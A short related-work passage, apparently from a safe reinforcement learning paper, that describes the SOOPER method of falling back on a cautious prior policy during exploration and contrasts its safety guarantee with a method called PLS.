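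*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) introduces SOOPER, which keeps a cautious policy as a fallback while the agent learns a new one. The cautious policy can come from offline data or a simulator, and SOOPER switches to it when further exploration might be unsafe. The paper proves that the agent stays safe throughout learning and approaches an optimal policy. PLS has no such guarantee. However, SOOPER depends on the fallback being safe, and an offline policy may not be. For example, CPQ's policy in CarRun had more than three times the permitted cost before fine-tuning.
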